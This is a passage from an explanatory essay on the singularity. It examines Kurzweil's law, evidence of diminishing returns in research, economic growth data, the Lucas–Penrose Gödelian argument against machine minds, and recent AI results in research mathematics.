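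The reply could also make the law impossible to refute. If computing stagnated for ten years, a defender could say that the next S-curve had not begun yet. To be testable, the law has to specify a quantity, a growth rate and a maximum delay. Kurzweil deserves credit for coming close to this with his 2001 formula, which predicted that doubling times would keep getting shorter. On current figures, they have more than doubled since then. This refutes the double exponential for computing per dollar, but not the more modest claim that price-performance has kept growing exponentially through several changes of technology. That claim would be clearly refuted if the doubling time kept increasing for, say, two decades while research spending did not fall.

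### The charge of faith

Some critics think that believers in the singularity have no real interest in such tests. The philosopher John Gray says that the belief echoes apocalyptic myths in which a great event is about to interrupt history. Kelly compares the singularity to the Rapture, in which some Christians believe Jesus will return and carry the faithful to heaven. In both stories, he writes, people who live long enough receive repaired bodies and eternal life without having to die. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter, accuses Kurzweil of treating a trend as proof that it must continue.

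The resemblance to religion has no bearing on whether the singularity will happen. People's hopes, whatever the reasons for them, don't determine the price of computing. Motives do matter where a conclusion relies on judgement, such as in choosing milestones or estimating the computing power of a brain. Someone who hopes to live until 2045 and then be rescued from death may choose badly without noticing, so his choices should be checked, but once other people have checked them, his motives are no longer relevant.

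Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argue more carefully in *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012) that people believe in the singularity on faith, without sufficient evidence or argument. They compare the case for the singularity with the kinds of argument that could make it rational to believe in a momentous future event, and find that it fits none of them. They explicitly do not conclude that the singularity won't come. Their objection is to the evidence rather than to believers' motives, so a good enough argument would answer it, and it has to be made separately against each version of the singularity. It has some force against Kurzweil's timetable, because by 2024 the price of computing had fallen much less than on the curve he had used to derive his dates of 2029 and 2045, but he kept both dates.

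## Diminishing returns in research

Growing budgets can hide diminishing returns, as the square-root version of Kurzweil's model showed. Economists have tried to separate the two effects by counting researchers as well as measuring the progress they make. Their results give critics of the singularity a better argument than S-curves do, because the fall in returns has already happened and critics don't have to guess where progress will reach a limit.

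### Progress per researcher

Economists who study innovation often start from an identity:

rate of progress = research productivity × research effort

The rate of progress, measured as a percentage gain per year, equals research productivity multiplied by research effort, which is roughly the number of people doing research. The equation is true by definition, because research productivity is calculated by dividing the rate of progress by research effort. It is useful because anyone who extends a curve of progress has to say which of the two factors will keep it going. If a hundred people once raised a crop's yield by 2 percent a year, and a thousand people now achieve the same 2 percent, yield is growing at the same rate but research productivity has fallen to a tenth of what it was.

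In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with the growth it produced, for the whole US economy and for several technologies. They measured effort as spending on research and development divided by the wages of highly educated workers, so that a rise in scientists' pay would not count as extra effort. Since the 1930s, effort had risen 23-fold while research productivity had fallen 41-fold, or by about 5 percent a year. At that rate, productivity halves every thirteen or fourteen years, so the country must double its research effort just as often to keep growing at the same pace.

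Figures for a whole economy could mislead because they rely on total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't account for, which depends on much besides research. Researchers might also be spread over a growing range of products, each still as easy to improve as ever. The four economists therefore examined narrow cases where progress has an obvious measure. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat had grown fairly steadily for decades, while the effort to raise them had multiplied. Research productivity had also fallen at most companies listed on the stock market.

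Cancer research only partly fits the pattern. The years of life saved per published clinical trial rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006.

Nintil, a blog that reviewed the paper critically, mentions a follow-up in which Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund applied the same method to companies in Germany and China and found falls there too. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a survey of the paper and related research, accepts the general pattern but, as its title implies, with exceptions.

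### Moore's law with a growing workforce

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Bloom and colleagues calculated from the research budgets of chip makers and their suppliers that maintaining this pace required more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Because the rate of progress had stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or by about 6.7 percent a year. The number of researchers grew at about the same rate and offset the decline, so a chart of transistor counts shows neither change.

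Transistor counts doubled 21 or 22 times in those years, so by the same figures each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the last. In the growth equation dx/dt = k·x^r, this corresponds to r of about 0.8 when the number of researchers is constant.

The table compares two scenarios for chip makers, one in which their research staff stays at its current size and one in which it continues to grow by 6.7 percent a year.

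| Years from now | Growing workforce | Constant workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 times better | 14 times better |
| 20 | 1,024 times | 81 times |
| 30 | about 33,000 times | about 300 times |

The constant workforce still improves chips 300-fold in 30 years, but it takes 42 years to achieve what the growing workforce does in 20. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, close to the growth rate of world population, progress eventually settles at about 5 percent a year. That is still exponential growth, with a doubling about every 13 years.

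These calculations ignore physical limits and assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, that explains some of the measured fall, and a hiring freeze would do less harm than the table suggests.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of the paper, questions whether constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Measured by transistors added to a chip, each researcher achieved vastly more in 2014 than in 1971. This objection counts against the claim that scientists have become worse at their jobs, but it doesn't help Kurzweil, because his law is about percentage growth.

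### Innovations per head

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, compared a model in which technology advances exponentially without limit with one in which it approaches an economic limit. The second model fitted his data better. It implied that technology had already reached 85 percent of the limit and would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038.

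Huebner took a list of about 7,200 innovations since the end of the Dark Ages from a history of science and technology and divided their number by world population. By this measure, innovation peaked in 1873. He also used US patents per head, which, according to Reason's (2005) summary, peaked in 1915, had halved by 1985, and had recovered to 75 percent of the peak by 1999. Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a copy of a *New Scientist* report, notes that much of Thomas Edison's career fell between the two peaks. Huebner extrapolated the decline and expected innovation per head to fall to its Dark Ages level by 2024.

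Most of the problems with Huebner's measure come from dividing by population. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so the number of innovations per year could have risen considerably while the number per head fell. The United States had almost three times as many people in 1999 as in 1915, so the number of patents about doubled even though the rate per head fell to 75 percent of its earlier level. The total matters more for technological progress, because one inventor's discovery is available to everyone. *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) treated the finding as a decline in the proportion of the world's people who produce innovations. That could happen simply because population grew fastest in countries with few laboratories.

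John Smart, the president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, replied that innovation increasingly happens inside machines, where people no longer notice it. A historian might list the microprocessor once and omit the thousands of design changes that made it a million times better. This is a reasonable complaint about the list, but if hidden innovation can make up for any decline, no list could be evidence against acceleration. A better test is to measure what the machines can do, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips. They found rapid progress, as Smart would expect, but also a large fall in progress per researcher.

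The patent figures now count against Huebner. US residents received about 84,000 patents in 1999 and about 167,000 in 2019, while the population grew by less than a fifth, so patents per head have passed the peak of 1915. Applications were already rising fast when he published. *Global Trends in Patenting*, from the US National Science Foundation, counted more than 390,000 in 2005, including those from abroad, 9 percent more than the year before. But companies also file patents to block competitors or to have something to bargain with, so patent counts are too unreliable a measure of inventiveness to support either side.

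### Are discoveries less disruptive?

In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure what kind of contribution research makes, using 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that when a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later authors cite the discovery and stop citing what came before it. For each paper, they looked at later works that cite the paper, its references, or both. If a of these cite only the paper, b cite both, and c cite only its references, then

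disruptiveness = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

The score runs from 1, when a paper has completely displaced its predecessors, to −1, when everyone who cites it also cites them. Measured five years after publication, the average score was more than 90 percent lower for papers published in 2010 than for those published in 1945 in every broad field. For patents, the average fell by 79 to 92 percent between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field.

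Vincent Holst and colleagues objected in 2024 that missing data could produce this decline. If a database contains no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Many of these papers do have references in print. The missing references are more common for older papers, so the average score falls as record-keeping improves. When Holst and colleagues removed papers with no recorded references, the decline almost disappeared. Other critics pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, which makes later authors more likely to cite at least one of a paper's sources and so lowers its score.

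Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remained statistically significant even with their critics' data and exclusions. Their result counters the claim that there is no decline, but with millions of papers, even a very small decline can be statistically significant. The original figure of more than 90 percent is therefore doubtful, and the two groups have not agreed on a replacement.

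Whether papers and patents have really become less disruptive matters less than the publicity suggested. Even in the original study, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents per year stayed about the same, because the total number published grew so much. A real decline would therefore be another case of greater effort offsetting falling returns. The results for chips and crops don't rely on citations, so they would be unaffected if the decline turned out not to be real.

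### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves applied the idea of diminishing returns to AI itself. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, they argued that human-level machines would not arrive by 2045, when Kurzweil expected the singularity. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a page by a group that studies forecasts of AI, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

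1. Faster computers only run existing programs faster, so human-level machines also need much better software.
2. Engineers could get this software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045, because progress is irregular and each discovery exposes something more complicated to explain.
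4. Copying a brain requires knowledge of how its parts behave as well as a good scan, and this knowledge isn't growing exponentially either.
5. AI research is far from creating an equivalent from scratch, and increasing complexity slows it down too.

Allen and Greaves argue that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They call this growing difficulty the "complexity brake". A computer chip contains billions of identical transistors, so someone who understands one understands them all. In the brain, they write, evolution and experience have refined every circuit separately, and understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more". The economist Arnold Kling quotes their explanation in *The Complexity Brake* and suggests that cancer research and macroeconomics suffer from the same problem.

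They did not claim that human-level machines were impossible, and wrote that a singularity "might one day occur". Their evidence was also thin. AI Impacts observes that slow progress can't show that a field will miss a particular date unless past progress and the remaining distance are measured in comparable terms. Scientific complexity also doesn't always increase. One of Kling's readers remarked that the world was hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. Another answered that Newton had uncovered complexity that nobody knew existed. Both can be right, since a new theory may raise harder questions while making the old ones easy, and an engineer who needs only the old answers would still benefit.

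Kurzweil replied a week later, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, according to *Kurzweil responds* (2011), which reprints the opening of the reply. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post with long extracts from both sides, contains his main arguments. Allen and Greaves had said that extrapolated laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil compared his law with thermodynamics, in which each molecule moves unpredictably but the gas as a whole is highly predictable. The comparison is weak because a small container of gas holds more than a billion billion molecules obeying the same fixed rules, while the history of computing contains five technologies.

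His argument about the brain is better. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each had its own design, he wrote, the brain's plan would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes. But evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome, which contains tens of millions of bytes of design information by his estimate. Most of the brain's structure must therefore come from repeated patterns and from learning, which AI systems can also do.

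This refutes the claim that evolution separately designed every circuit, but it doesn't show that the repeated patterns are easy to find or understand. A short computer program can behave in ways that take years to explain, and Kurzweil admitted that the translation of the genome into a brain is "not straightforward".

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can build a working model of the brain without knowing why it thinks, if scanners become precise enough to record how the brain works as well as how it is built. Kurzweil instead wanted scientists to learn how particular types of neurons and modules process information, and to use those methods in AI. Allen and Greaves had anticipated the scanning argument, arguing that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*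 repeats this comparison. Nobody has yet copied a human brain, but *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026), from the Allen Institute, which Allen founded, says that it "might happen in our lifetime" and that a small animal's brain function could follow within several years. These researchers' expectations are compatible with Allen's view that 2045 is too early.

The bird comparison helps Allen and Greaves less with the remaining route, creating intelligence from scratch, because aeroplanes fly without simulating birds. Engineers took this route to build large language models. They set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and a computer changes these little by little until the network predicts the next word of a text well. Nobody writes rules of grammar or a theory of human reasoning into it. Such models can translate, write computer programs and pass professional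 examinations, and in 2025 some reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Allen and Greaves wrote that software of the required kind needs "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". That was false for all the abilities that trained networks already have. It could still be true of abilities they lack, but a critic would now have to name the ability and explain why training cannot produce it. Ignorance of the brain is no longer a sufficient reason to think training will fail, particularly as engineers build these networks without understanding in any detail how they work.

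Diminishing returns also appear in this method, in a different form. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls slowly as computing increases. By their formula, reducing the error by a tenth takes about eight times as much computing. Better methods have partly compensated for this. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. This is the sort of measure AI Impacts had asked for, and it contradicts the view that AI research wasn't improving exponentially. But the number of AI researchers also grew quickly, so progress per researcher may have fallen, as it did for chips.

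### Slow growth, cheap computing and lost jobs

Other economists find no sign of accelerating technology in economic growth. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon argues that the great inventions of the century after 1870, such as electric light, running water and the car, transformed life in ways that could happen only once. In his figures, US total factor productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, and by only 0.4 percent from 2004 to 2014. Computers and the Internet produced one good decade of growth in between. He expected output per hour of work to grow by 1.2 percent a year until 2040.

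So far he has been too pessimistic. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour outside farming grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019 and has grown by about 2 percent a year since then. The recent rate is close to the average since the Second World War and well below the roughly 3 percent of the decade after 1995, so the improvement is not evidence of a singularity.

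Slow economic growth is nevertheless weak evidence about when human-level machines will arrive. Transistor counts rose more than a millionfold while growth by Gordon's measure mostly slowed. A technology can improve enormously while most of the economy, from restaurants to house building, changes little. Gordon's figures do count against Kurzweil's extension of his law to technology as a whole.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asks how an approaching singularity would show up in economic statistics. He defines the singularity as a boundary beyond which computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether this can happen depends on how easily computing replaces other things. Suppose the price of computing halves. If firms respond by buying less than twice as much, computing's share of their costs falls, and growth depends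 increasingly on whatever didn't become cheaper, such as land or a nurse's time. If they buy more than twice as much, the share rises, and the economy's growth rate moves towards computing's growth rate.

Nordhaus tested for this and for other signs, including faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to owners of capital. Most of the tests were negative. The trends that did point towards a singularity were so slow that reaching one would take about a century.

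His data come from a period when computers could replace only a small part of human work, which limits what the tests can predict. A human-level machine would by definition be a good substitute for people in cognitive tasks, so its arrival would change the relationship he measured. The tests would give warning if machines replaced people gradually, but perhaps very little if machines mastered the last difficult tasks at about the same time.

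Some of the figures are now moving in the direction Nordhaus looked for. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested about $150 billion in 2023 and more than $400 billion in 2025, much of it in AI data centres. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. However, he was measuring what companies spent on the equipment, not what they produced with it. Much of the equipment was also imported, and imports don't add to US output.

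Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, thinks automation could stop progress in machine intelligence before it reaches human level. In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), he argues that machines well below that level will be able to do most routine jobs. Mass unemployment would follow, people without wages would stop buying, and companies that couldn't sell their products would have no reason to invest in better machines.

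Each step in this argument is possible, but the last doesn't reliably follow from the others. A company that replaces its own workers saves all of their wages and loses only a tiny part of its sales, so each company has a reason to keep automating even if all of them suffer as a result. Governments could support demand by taxing profits and paying the unemployed, and they might fund AI for military purposes regardless of consumer spending. The collapse has not begun. US unemployment stayed between about 4 and 5 percent in 2025 while investment in AI rose to record levels. Ford's argument describes one way progress could stall, but job losses would first have to cause a severe and lasting depression.

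### Why the date moves and the possibility remains

If research effort stays constant, falling returns make human-level machines arrive later than past progress would suggest. The length of the delay depends on how steeply the difficulty rises. If AI resembles chips, with each doubling of performance taking 14 percent more research than the last, then ten doublings take about twice as much research as they would with constant returns. If it resembles the economy as a whole, the delay is much longer, because the figures of Bloom and colleagues imply that each doubling of total factor productivity takes almost nine times as much research as the last. The steady gains in language models look more like those in chips, but nobody has measured the research effort behind them well enough to be confident.

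Research effort is now growing so fast that falling returns may hardly delay progress. This growth can't last long, because at its 2023 to 2025 rate, the four companies' investment would be as large as the entire US economy within about ten years. Rapid growth in spending can therefore support forecasts of human-level machines in the next few years, but not forecasts for the 2040s. If such machines haven't been built when spending levels off, progress should slow noticeably, unless many AI systems are working as researchers by then.

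Diminishing returns do not support the conclusion that machines will never match people. As long as research productivity falls without reaching zero, a fixed target takes a finite amount of research, which a constant workforce will eventually complete, though a shrinking one might not. If the number of researchers fell by 1 percent a year forever, their total future work would equal only a hundred years of research at the present level. Even that would improve a technology like chips almost 40,000-fold, if physics allowed it.

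For diminishing returns to keep machines below the human level forever, returns would have to fall to zero before machines reached it. The data on chips, crops and patents show no sign of such a barrier, and the human brain is a physical object that already works at that level. To show that machines can never match humans, a critic has to argue that a brain can do something no machine can, and statistics on research cannot settle that question.

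## The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that a mind can do something no machine can comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving statements about whole numbers cannot prove some true ones. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argue that people can see the truth of statements the rules cannot prove, so human mathematicians do not work by mechanical rules and no computer can match them. Unlike the claim that a task needs too much computing, this would hold even for a computer with unlimited time and memory. Most logicians who have examined the argument reject it, and they largely agree on where it goes wrong.

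### How to build the unprovable sentence

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a clerk could apply without understanding them. Peano Arithmetic, the standard example, has axioms for addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that for every consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence about whole numbers that the system cannot prove.

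For a given system F, the construction goes like this:

1. Give every formula and every proof in F a code number. Claims about formulas and proofs then become claims about numbers.
2. Checking whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another is a mechanical calculation, so F can express it in arithmetic.
3. Some formulas contain a blank for a number. Filling the blank with the formula's own code number turns it into a sentence, its "self-application". Now write the formula "F has no proof of the self-application of formula number __", and let its code number be u.
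4. Fill the blank with u. The result, G, is the claim that F has no proof of the self-application of formula number u. But that self-application is G itself, so G amounts to the claim that F has no proof of G.

If F proved G, that proof would have a code number, and F could prove by calculation that the number codes a proof of G. F would then have proved the denial of G as well. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G. Since G is the statement that F does not prove G, G is true.

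Most of the dispute depends on the "if" in "if F is consistent, then G". In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman (1995) explains that even Peano Arithmetic can prove this conditional. If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### Lucas's argument

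Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine works by definite rules, so a formal system can represent it. Its built-in assumptions are the axioms, its operations are the rules of inference, and the sentences it can produce as true are the theorems.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
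4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
5. The same goes for every machine, so no mind is a machine.

An engineer could add the machine's Gödel sentence to it as a new axiom, but the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. The engineer could also program the machine to keep adding such sentences forever. Lucas answers that this program has a finite description too, so the system it produces has its own Gödel sentence.

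Alan Turing had considered this kind of argument in 1950. He replied that people also give wrong answers, and that someone who beats one machine has not beaten every machine at once, because another might answer correctly. Lucas rightly says that he doesn't need to beat them all at once. Anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must think it is some particular machine, and Lucas only has to find a fault in whichever one his opponent names.

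It is less clear that the fault matters. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Nobody would conclude from this that other people's minds work on a different principle from his.

The third step fails. In 1960, Hilary Putnam pointed out, in response to an earlier version of the argument, that a person given a system F can normally establish only the conditional "if F is consistent, then G", which F can prove too. To establish G itself, which F cannot do, the person must know that F is consistent, and this can be extremely hard. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, the philosopher Peter Koellner (2018) gives the example of adding the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with prime numbers, to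 Peano Arithmetic as an axiom. The enlarged system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so anyone who could tell whether it was consistent could claim the million-dollar prize for settling the hypothesis.

A defender could say that an ideal mathematician, with unlimited time and no lapses of attention, would know whether each system is consistent. No machine can do this for every system, so to assume that the ideal mathematician can is to assume the conclusion, as Koellner remarks.

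Lucas saw this difficulty and argued that a machine equivalent to a human mind is consistent if people are. Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system can prove anything, while people are selective about what they assert and give up one of two beliefs when they notice a conflict. He compared people's contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions. He also thought that a mind could reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, because Gödel had ruled out only a formal proof inside the system.

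Even if people can know that they are consistent, they can conclude from this that F is consistent only if they also know that F matches their minds. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that nobody could discover this match by introspection. A detailed brain scan might reveal it, but a machine running F could learn the same thing from the same scan without contradiction, because the information would come from outside F. And if informal grounds are enough for a person, a machine could also hold its own consistency as a well-supported belief rather than a theorem.

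Also, even if Lucas's argument is sound, it does not rule out artificial minds. He allowed that engineers might one day build a system from the valves and relays of his time that was so complex it had "a mind of its own". He would no longer call it a machine, because nobody could work out even the limits of its behaviour from its parts. This exception doesn't cover software on an ordinary computer, which follows definite rules however surprising the results.

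### Penrose's first argument

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He used a form of the theorem that deals with computations that never stop. He numbered all the computations that take a single number as input, and supposed that A is a sound procedure for detecting those that never stop. This means that if A stops when given the numbers q and n, then computation q never stops on input n. When A is given the same number twice, its result depends on only one number, so A used in this way is itself on the list, say as computation k. Running A on k and k is then the same as running computation k on input k. If this run stopped, A's soundness would imply that it never stops. So it never stops, and A fails to detect this, although anyone who knows that A is sound can work it out.

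Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find mathematical truth. Chalmers accepts this, because mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound. Penrose finds that possibility incredible. He argues that mathematicians convince one another by steps that anyone can see are valid, so they could not be relying on obscure rules that nobody can check.

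This argument confuses the steps of a proof with the process by which a brain judges them. A student can check every line of a proof without knowing what her neurons are doing. Chalmers notes that a program simulating a whole brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert such a program into an equivalent list, but the rules may then be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were sound.

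Penrose (1996), replying to Chalmers, Feferman and seven other critics, conceded that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible but thought it far-fetched. He argued that it would have to settle questions that the usual axioms of set theory cannot, an ability that would not have helped our remote ancestors survive. He found it more plausible that natural selection had favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. But natural selection could equally have favoured a general, computational capacity for learning, and mathematics could be a by-product of it.

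Some critics argue instead that people make errors, and that Gödel's theorem does not limit a machine that reasons as unsoundly as they do. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that he is concerned with what they could establish in principle. He adds that if mathematical reasoning itself were unsound, science would collapse with it. Chalmers also avoids relying on human error, because that would imply that no sound machine could ever match human arithmetic.

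### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof could ever solve, or both.

He starts by supposing that the theorems an ideal mathematician could ever prove are exactly the output of some machine. These theorems are all true, so the machine is consistent, and by the first incompleteness theorem there is some truth of arithmetic that it never outputs. The mathematician therefore cannot prove that truth, and cannot prove its denial either, because the denial is false. So if the mind is a machine, there are problems it can never solve. Gödel believed that the mind was not a machine and that no problem was permanently beyond it, but he did not claim to have proved either belief.

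Koellner examined whether anyone could do better than Gödel, using a formal theory with axioms for truth, for proof in a formal system, and for what an ideal mathematician can prove. The axioms are generous to Lucas and Penrose. The ideal mathematician knows every truth of pure logic, for example, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Gödel's either-or is provable in this theory. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson had established what else the theory allows:

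| Claim about the ideal mathematician | Compatible with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some machine has exactly the same mathematical output | Yes |
| The mathematician knows that some machine does | Yes |
| There is a particular machine that the mathematician knows to be the one | No |

The last two rows differ as knowing that a lottery has a winner differs from knowing who won. Lucas and the early Penrose had a good argument for the last row but needed to refute the first row. The first row is compatible with all the axioms, so no argument from them can refute it. A defender must add an assumption, as Penrose did in 1994.

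Feferman's dissent is different, because he himself found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible. He objected that Penrose's argument gave him no new reason to think so. He listed many technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind* but did not think that correcting them would change Penrose's case. He also rejected Penrose's suggestion that mathematicians must grasp a realm of abstract objects to trust their axioms. Logicians can sometimes justify a strong system by reducing it to a weaker one that they have better reason to accept.

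### Penrose's second argument

Penrose's new argument in *Shadows of the Mind* does not require anyone to inspect F and find it sound. In the version he gave in 1996, "I am F" is short for "F contains every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use". The reasoning then runs:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On my supposition the new axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
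3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just established that if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. F contains all my methods, so F can establish this conditional too. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ can prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. This contradicts step 3, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for any other system.

Chalmers considered this argument much better than the earlier ones and thought most critics had missed it. It replaces the implausible claim that I can check F with the seemingly modest claim that I know my own methods are sound.

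Chalmers, building on a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, found that certainty about one's own soundness produces a contradiction by itself. Take a sentence S that amounts to "I do not believe S". If I believed S, I would notice that I did, and I would also believe that I did not, so my beliefs would be inconsistent. Since I can work this out and am certain that my beliefs are consistent, I conclude that I do not believe S. But that conclusion is S, so I now believe S and my beliefs are inconsistent. This reasoning does not assume that I am a machine, so Penrose's contradiction need not come from the assumption he blames, that F captures human reasoning.

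Penrose replied that Chalmers's contradiction comes from allowing beliefs about anything at all. He restricted the conclusions to sentences of the form "this computation never stops". S is not of that form, so the contradiction does not arise. He described an imaginary oracle that asserts all the true sentences of this form and no others, and that can consistently trust itself.

The restriction protects the oracle from paradox, but it does not clearly protect the argument. The argument also uses "I am F" and the conditional in step 4, and neither is a claim that some computation never stops. Penrose allows such claims in the reasoner's private thoughts, but his conclusion is only as certain as those thoughts. If the reasoner is certain of them without restriction, the threat of paradox returns.

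Attempts to make Penrose's argument precise have run into difficulties with the notion of truth. According to Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, the argument seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, which makes its premises inconsistent, and the usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or bring in assumptions of their own. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, built a consistent theory in which truth and provability can apply to sentences about themselves. In this theory, Penrose's argument is invalid, and neither half of Gödel's either-or can be proved or refuted. Gödel had hoped that solving the paradoxes of self-reference would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner's solution does not provide that proof. A different theory of truth might, but he gives reasons to doubt that any plausible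 one will.

### Non-computable physics in the brain

Penrose thinks the brain is a physical object, so if its thinking is not computable, some of its physics must also be non-computable. As far as anyone knows, a computer with enough time could simulate the established laws of physics to any desired accuracy, using random numbers where quantum theory predicts only probabilities. Penrose therefore looks to a process that physicists do not fully understand, in which a quantum state with several possible outcomes collapses to one. He proposes that gravity causes this collapse and that a future theory will show it to be non-computable. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that the brain uses this process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

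Other scientists have mostly been unconvinced. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that disturbances in the warm, wet brain would destroy such quantum states in about a ten-trillionth of a second, while neurons work on a scale of thousandths of a second. Hameroff and colleagues changed some of Tegmark's assumptions and arrived at 10 to 100 millionths of a second. In an experiment published in 2024, rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia, but it doesn't show that quantum effects are involved.

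Even clear evidence of quantum effects in neurons would not show that the brain does anything non-computable, because ordinary quantum mechanics is computable. Penrose needs a new law of physics, evidence that the law is non-computable, and a way for neurons to use it. No experiment supports the claim that such a law is non-computable. Penrose says that he has other motives for his physical ideas, but Chalmers is right that someone who rejects the argument from Gödel has little reason to expect non-computable physics in the brain.

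### Machines in research mathematics

Machines have become much better at mathematics, the field from which Lucas and Penrose drew their argument. In October 2025 OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had only found existing solutions in the literature, as The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. OpenAI's models produced original results the following year. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents OpenAI's work on ten long-standing open problems and notes that in May 2026 one of the company's models disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs in a finite set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

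AI systems also improved on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level math problems whose answers a program can check. When it appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One manuscript claims to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. About 42 percent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew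 Sutherland of MIT expects most of the work to be correct or repairable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, among the results without a Lean proof.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction in the two that depended on it, and the company revised fourteen others. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof. A Lean proof also doesn't establish that the formal statement expresses the theorem people care about, so mathematicians still have to read the results.

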